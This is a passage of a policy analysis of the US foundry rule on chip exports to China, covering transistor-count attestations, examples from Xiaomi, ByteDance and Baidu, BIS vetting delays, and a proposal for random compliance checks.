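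TSMC may have checked more than the transistor count. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported that before November 2026 TSMC could examine the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs. That could be a loose description of Note 1, which does not accept performance figures from Chinese designers. If the report is literally correct, TSMC was looking for fast chips with low transistor counts, which a count alone would miss.

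Foundries lost the option of relying on Chinese customers' specifications in January 2025, although Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, presents this change as a feature of the November rule. The new stoppages, which according to Morales threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars, resulted from the narrowing of the system in November. They are therefore weak evidence of the burden the system imposed while the count was available.

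### Xiaomi's phone processors

The XRING O1, a phone processor that Xiaomi launched in May 2025, illustrates how the rule treated an ordinary Chinese chip. TSMC could not use Xiaomi's datasheet because Xiaomi is headquartered in Beijing.

TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identifies TSMC as the manufacturer and the process as N3E, its second-generation 3-nanometer process. Liang and Li, in *Xiaomi vaults to 3nm with XRing O1*, give the transistor count as around 19 billion. Xiaomi puts the die at 109 square millimetres, so at 216 million transistors per square millimetre the density method gives:

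109 × 216 million ≈ 23.5 billion

Both figures are well under 30 billion, so TSMC could have cleared the O1 without a licence if it packaged the chip outside China. If it did not, an approved packager could have done so.

The outcome also looks correct. Xiaomi advertises 44 trillion operations per second for the chip's neural network unit. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, the unit contributes 352 to total processing performance. The graphics unit adds some more, but the total is still far below 1,600.

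However, a launch in May 2025 does not prove that anyone made an attestation. Wafers spend months in the factory and chips need more time for packaging, so TSMC could have shipped some of the first dies before 31 January. BIS could also have granted a licence.

The successor makes a stronger case because it came out well after the rule took effect. Xiaomi unveiled the XRING O3 in August 2026, with 24 billion transistors on a die of 133 square millimetres, according to HotHardware. It uses N3P, a version of the 3-nanometer process that TSMC describes as about 4 per cent denser than N3E. At 225 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate is:

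133 × 225 million ≈ 29.9 billion

That is just below the limit. Xiaomi may have chosen the die size with the limit in mind, or it may have wanted a chip of that size anyway. A packager that used a slightly higher density would have had to count from the layout file instead. Phone processors were about to outgrow the quick method when Chinese designers became unable to use the transistor count at all.

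The quantities were small. eWeek's *Xiaomi Launches Xring O3 Chip Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* relays a Reuters report that Xiaomi was aiming to ship 200,000 to 300,000 units of the O3. Xiaomi said total shipments of products with XRING chips had passed one million, but Reuters' sources said only about 150,000 of these were phones. The rule evidently did not stop Xiaomi, which had already put more than 20 billion yuan into the project, but it might have affected a designer with a hundredth of that budget very differently.

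Xiaomi has also designed an AI accelerator, the XRING O100, which is a harder case. Counterpoint Research describes it as a 6-nanometer chip that Xiaomi intends for phones, computers, robots and cars. Its manufacturer bonds the memory wafer directly to the logic wafer, which gives the chip a memory bandwidth of 1.22 terabytes per second, about four times that of Nvidia's L4 and 60 per cent of that of the larger A100.

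If a foundry outside China made the O100, a transistor count below 30 billion would have been enough to clear it before November 2026. The chip may well be outside 3A090.a, because it is not meant for data centers and may do too little arithmetic. But a company that can get this much bandwidth from an older process can build a strong chip for running language models without many transistors, and the transistor count would not distinguish that chip from a phone processor.

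### AI chips at Samsung

ByteDance's reported project comes closer to what BIS was worried about. In February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing a chip for inference (running trained AI models) and was in talks with Samsung to manufacture it. ByteDance wanted samples by the end of March and planned to produce at least 100,000 units that year, possibly rising to 350,000, according to TechNode (2026). The talks also covered memory supply.

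Republic World (2026) reported that ByteDance called the information inaccurate without saying which part was wrong, and that Samsung declined to comment. The story gained some credibility nine months later, when the Financial Times named ByteDance among the Samsung customers affected by the November rule, though it did not identify the chips involved.

Samsung could have made the chip, packaged it and attested to its transistor count without involving another company. If the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors but was fast enough to be controlled, detecting this would have depended on Samsung checking more than the count.

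Even if every attestation were honest and the chips really were below the thresholds, these quantities could give ByteDance a large amount of new computing power. If each chip had a total processing performance of 1,500, too low for either 3A090.a or 3A090.b, 100,000 of them would have a combined performance of 150 million. That is equal to about 9,500 of Nvidia's H100s and more than 12 times the level at which BIS now restricts data centers that serve Chinese companies. Linking so many weak chips is inefficient, but this matters less for inference than for training, because a company can run many copies of a model side by side.

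Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, shows why it is hard to infer the rule's effect from orders. The Financial Times (2025) reported that in 2024 Samsung sold Kunlun more than three years' supply of logic dies, and that Samsung's exports to China rose 54 per cent that year as Chinese companies stockpiled. At the planned rate of use, Kunlun's dies would last until 2027. Kunlun could keep selling AI chips throughout 2025 and 2026 without a foundry having to clear any new dies, so a fall in its orders for dies would not prove that the rule was having an effect.

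Chen and Wang report in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions* that Baidu later published a five-year plan for its Kunlun chips without naming a manufacturer. Baidu may have been looking for a Chinese foundry, or may have preferred not to draw attention to Samsung. The Financial Times still listed Kunlun among Samsung's customers in November 2026.

### BIS's capacity to vet companies

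The system also depends on BIS deciding applications reasonably quickly, and the signs are poor. In April 2026, BIS extended the authorized designers' deadline, partly to give itself more processing time. It did not say how many companies had applied or how many applications it had decided. The rule had then been in effect for 15 months, about two and a half times the 180 days it allows for an authorized designer's application.

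The packager list suggests the same thing. 이 counted 24 approved packagers in November 2026, the same number BIS started with, and the six South Korean names were the same. Unless BIS removed one company and added another, no packager had joined in 22 months. Few may have applied, BIS may have rejected those that did, or the applications may still have been pending.

Kevin Wolf said of the extension that designers from allied countries could carry on as before. A Korean or German designer with authorized status loses little while BIS catches up. But a Singaporean designer can no longer rely on the transistor count, so a slow decision affects it much as a refusal would.

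Fortune (2025) reported in September that US officials were looking for ways to reduce paperwork because they already had a significant volume of licence requests. Withdrawing validated status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories was expected to add 1,000 licence applications a year, according to a federal notice. That is nearly three times the 375 that BIS had expected from the foundry rule.

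Even 1,000 applications is a small share of the nearly 40,000 that BIS has handled a year, so volume alone probably doesn't explain the delay. Vetting a designer takes longer than licensing a routine shipment, and four departments have to agree on the result. More staff at BIS would speed up the vetting but might not help resolve a disagreement with the Defense Department.

The industry wants BIS to have more people. At a House hearing in April 2026, Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the administration's proposal to increase BIS's budget by $215 million, according to S&P Global. His group's members include every major chip designer and manufacturer. They would benefit from faster approvals, but industries rarely ask for a larger regulator, so the complaint about staffing deserves some weight. BIS did not respond to S&P Global's request for comment.

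A lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists "semiconductor designer whitelists" first among the issues the lobbyists expected to raise. A single filing is thin evidence, but it suggests that at least one company thought the subject worth paying for.

The winter of 2026–27 will further test BIS's capacity, because the agency will have to handle new licence requests as well as the applications due from authorized designers by 31 December. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule gives data centers that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, which means by 17 February 2027. Chinese phone makers and Singaporean designers also have new reasons to seek licences for chips that packagers used to clear. If BIS decides all of these late, the system will be much more burdensome than it was in 2025,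 even if every attestation is honest.

### Penalties, removals and diverted chips

The most direct evidence of dishonesty would be a penalty for a false attestation, or a controlled chip that investigators found with a prohibited user and traced to an approved company. The known dealings between TSMC and Sophgo don't provide such evidence, because Sophgo placed its orders before the lists existed. They mainly show how long such a case takes. In August 2026, 22 months after TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's product, Moolenaar was still describing TSMC's penalty as a possibility.

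That case began with a physical chip and a well-known customer. An investigation into a false count from spring 2025 could begin only once someone noticed it, and could easily take as long. So even if no violations had become public by the end of 2026, that would be weak evidence that companies had told the truth.

The length of the packager list and the Korean names on it had not changed by November 2026, so BIS had probably not expelled anyone. In their reports on Chinese designers' access to TSMC and Samsung, Reuters and the Financial Times describe companies using a route that the rule allowed, and do not accuse any packager of miscounting.

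Moolenaar's statement that foundries had followed the rule is some evidence that they did, because a congressional committee can ask for information that journalists cannot get. But a foundry complies by collecting the required attestation from an approved company, so it can comply every time and still ship a controlled chip if the packager's attestation is wrong.

A packager's attestation can clear a controlled chip even when the transistor count is accurate. If designers had exploited this gap in 2025 and 2026, there would still be no false attestations on record. A search for dishonest packagers would therefore miss the problem, and only measuring the chip's speed would reveal it.

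BIS has more information than the public. By the end of November 2026, foundries should have filed seven quarterly reports on authorized designers, and US export law generally keeps such filings confidential. BIS may have found suspicious customers in them and acted quietly, for instance by telling a foundry to stop a shipment. The reports would not have helped with the Xiaomi, ByteDance and Baidu cases above, because those companies cannot be authorized designers and foundries therefore had no duty to mention them.

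Random checks would provide better evidence at modest cost. Suppose BIS picked chip designs at random from those that packagers had cleared, opened one package of each and measured a working sample. If 1 per cent of the designs were above the thresholds, the chance that 100 checks would miss all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If one in a hundred designs were a controlled chip, the chance of finding none in 300 checks would be about 5 per cent. A clean result from 300 designs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true share was lower. BIS would have to draw the sample from packagers' records, and it could publish the totals without naming a customer.
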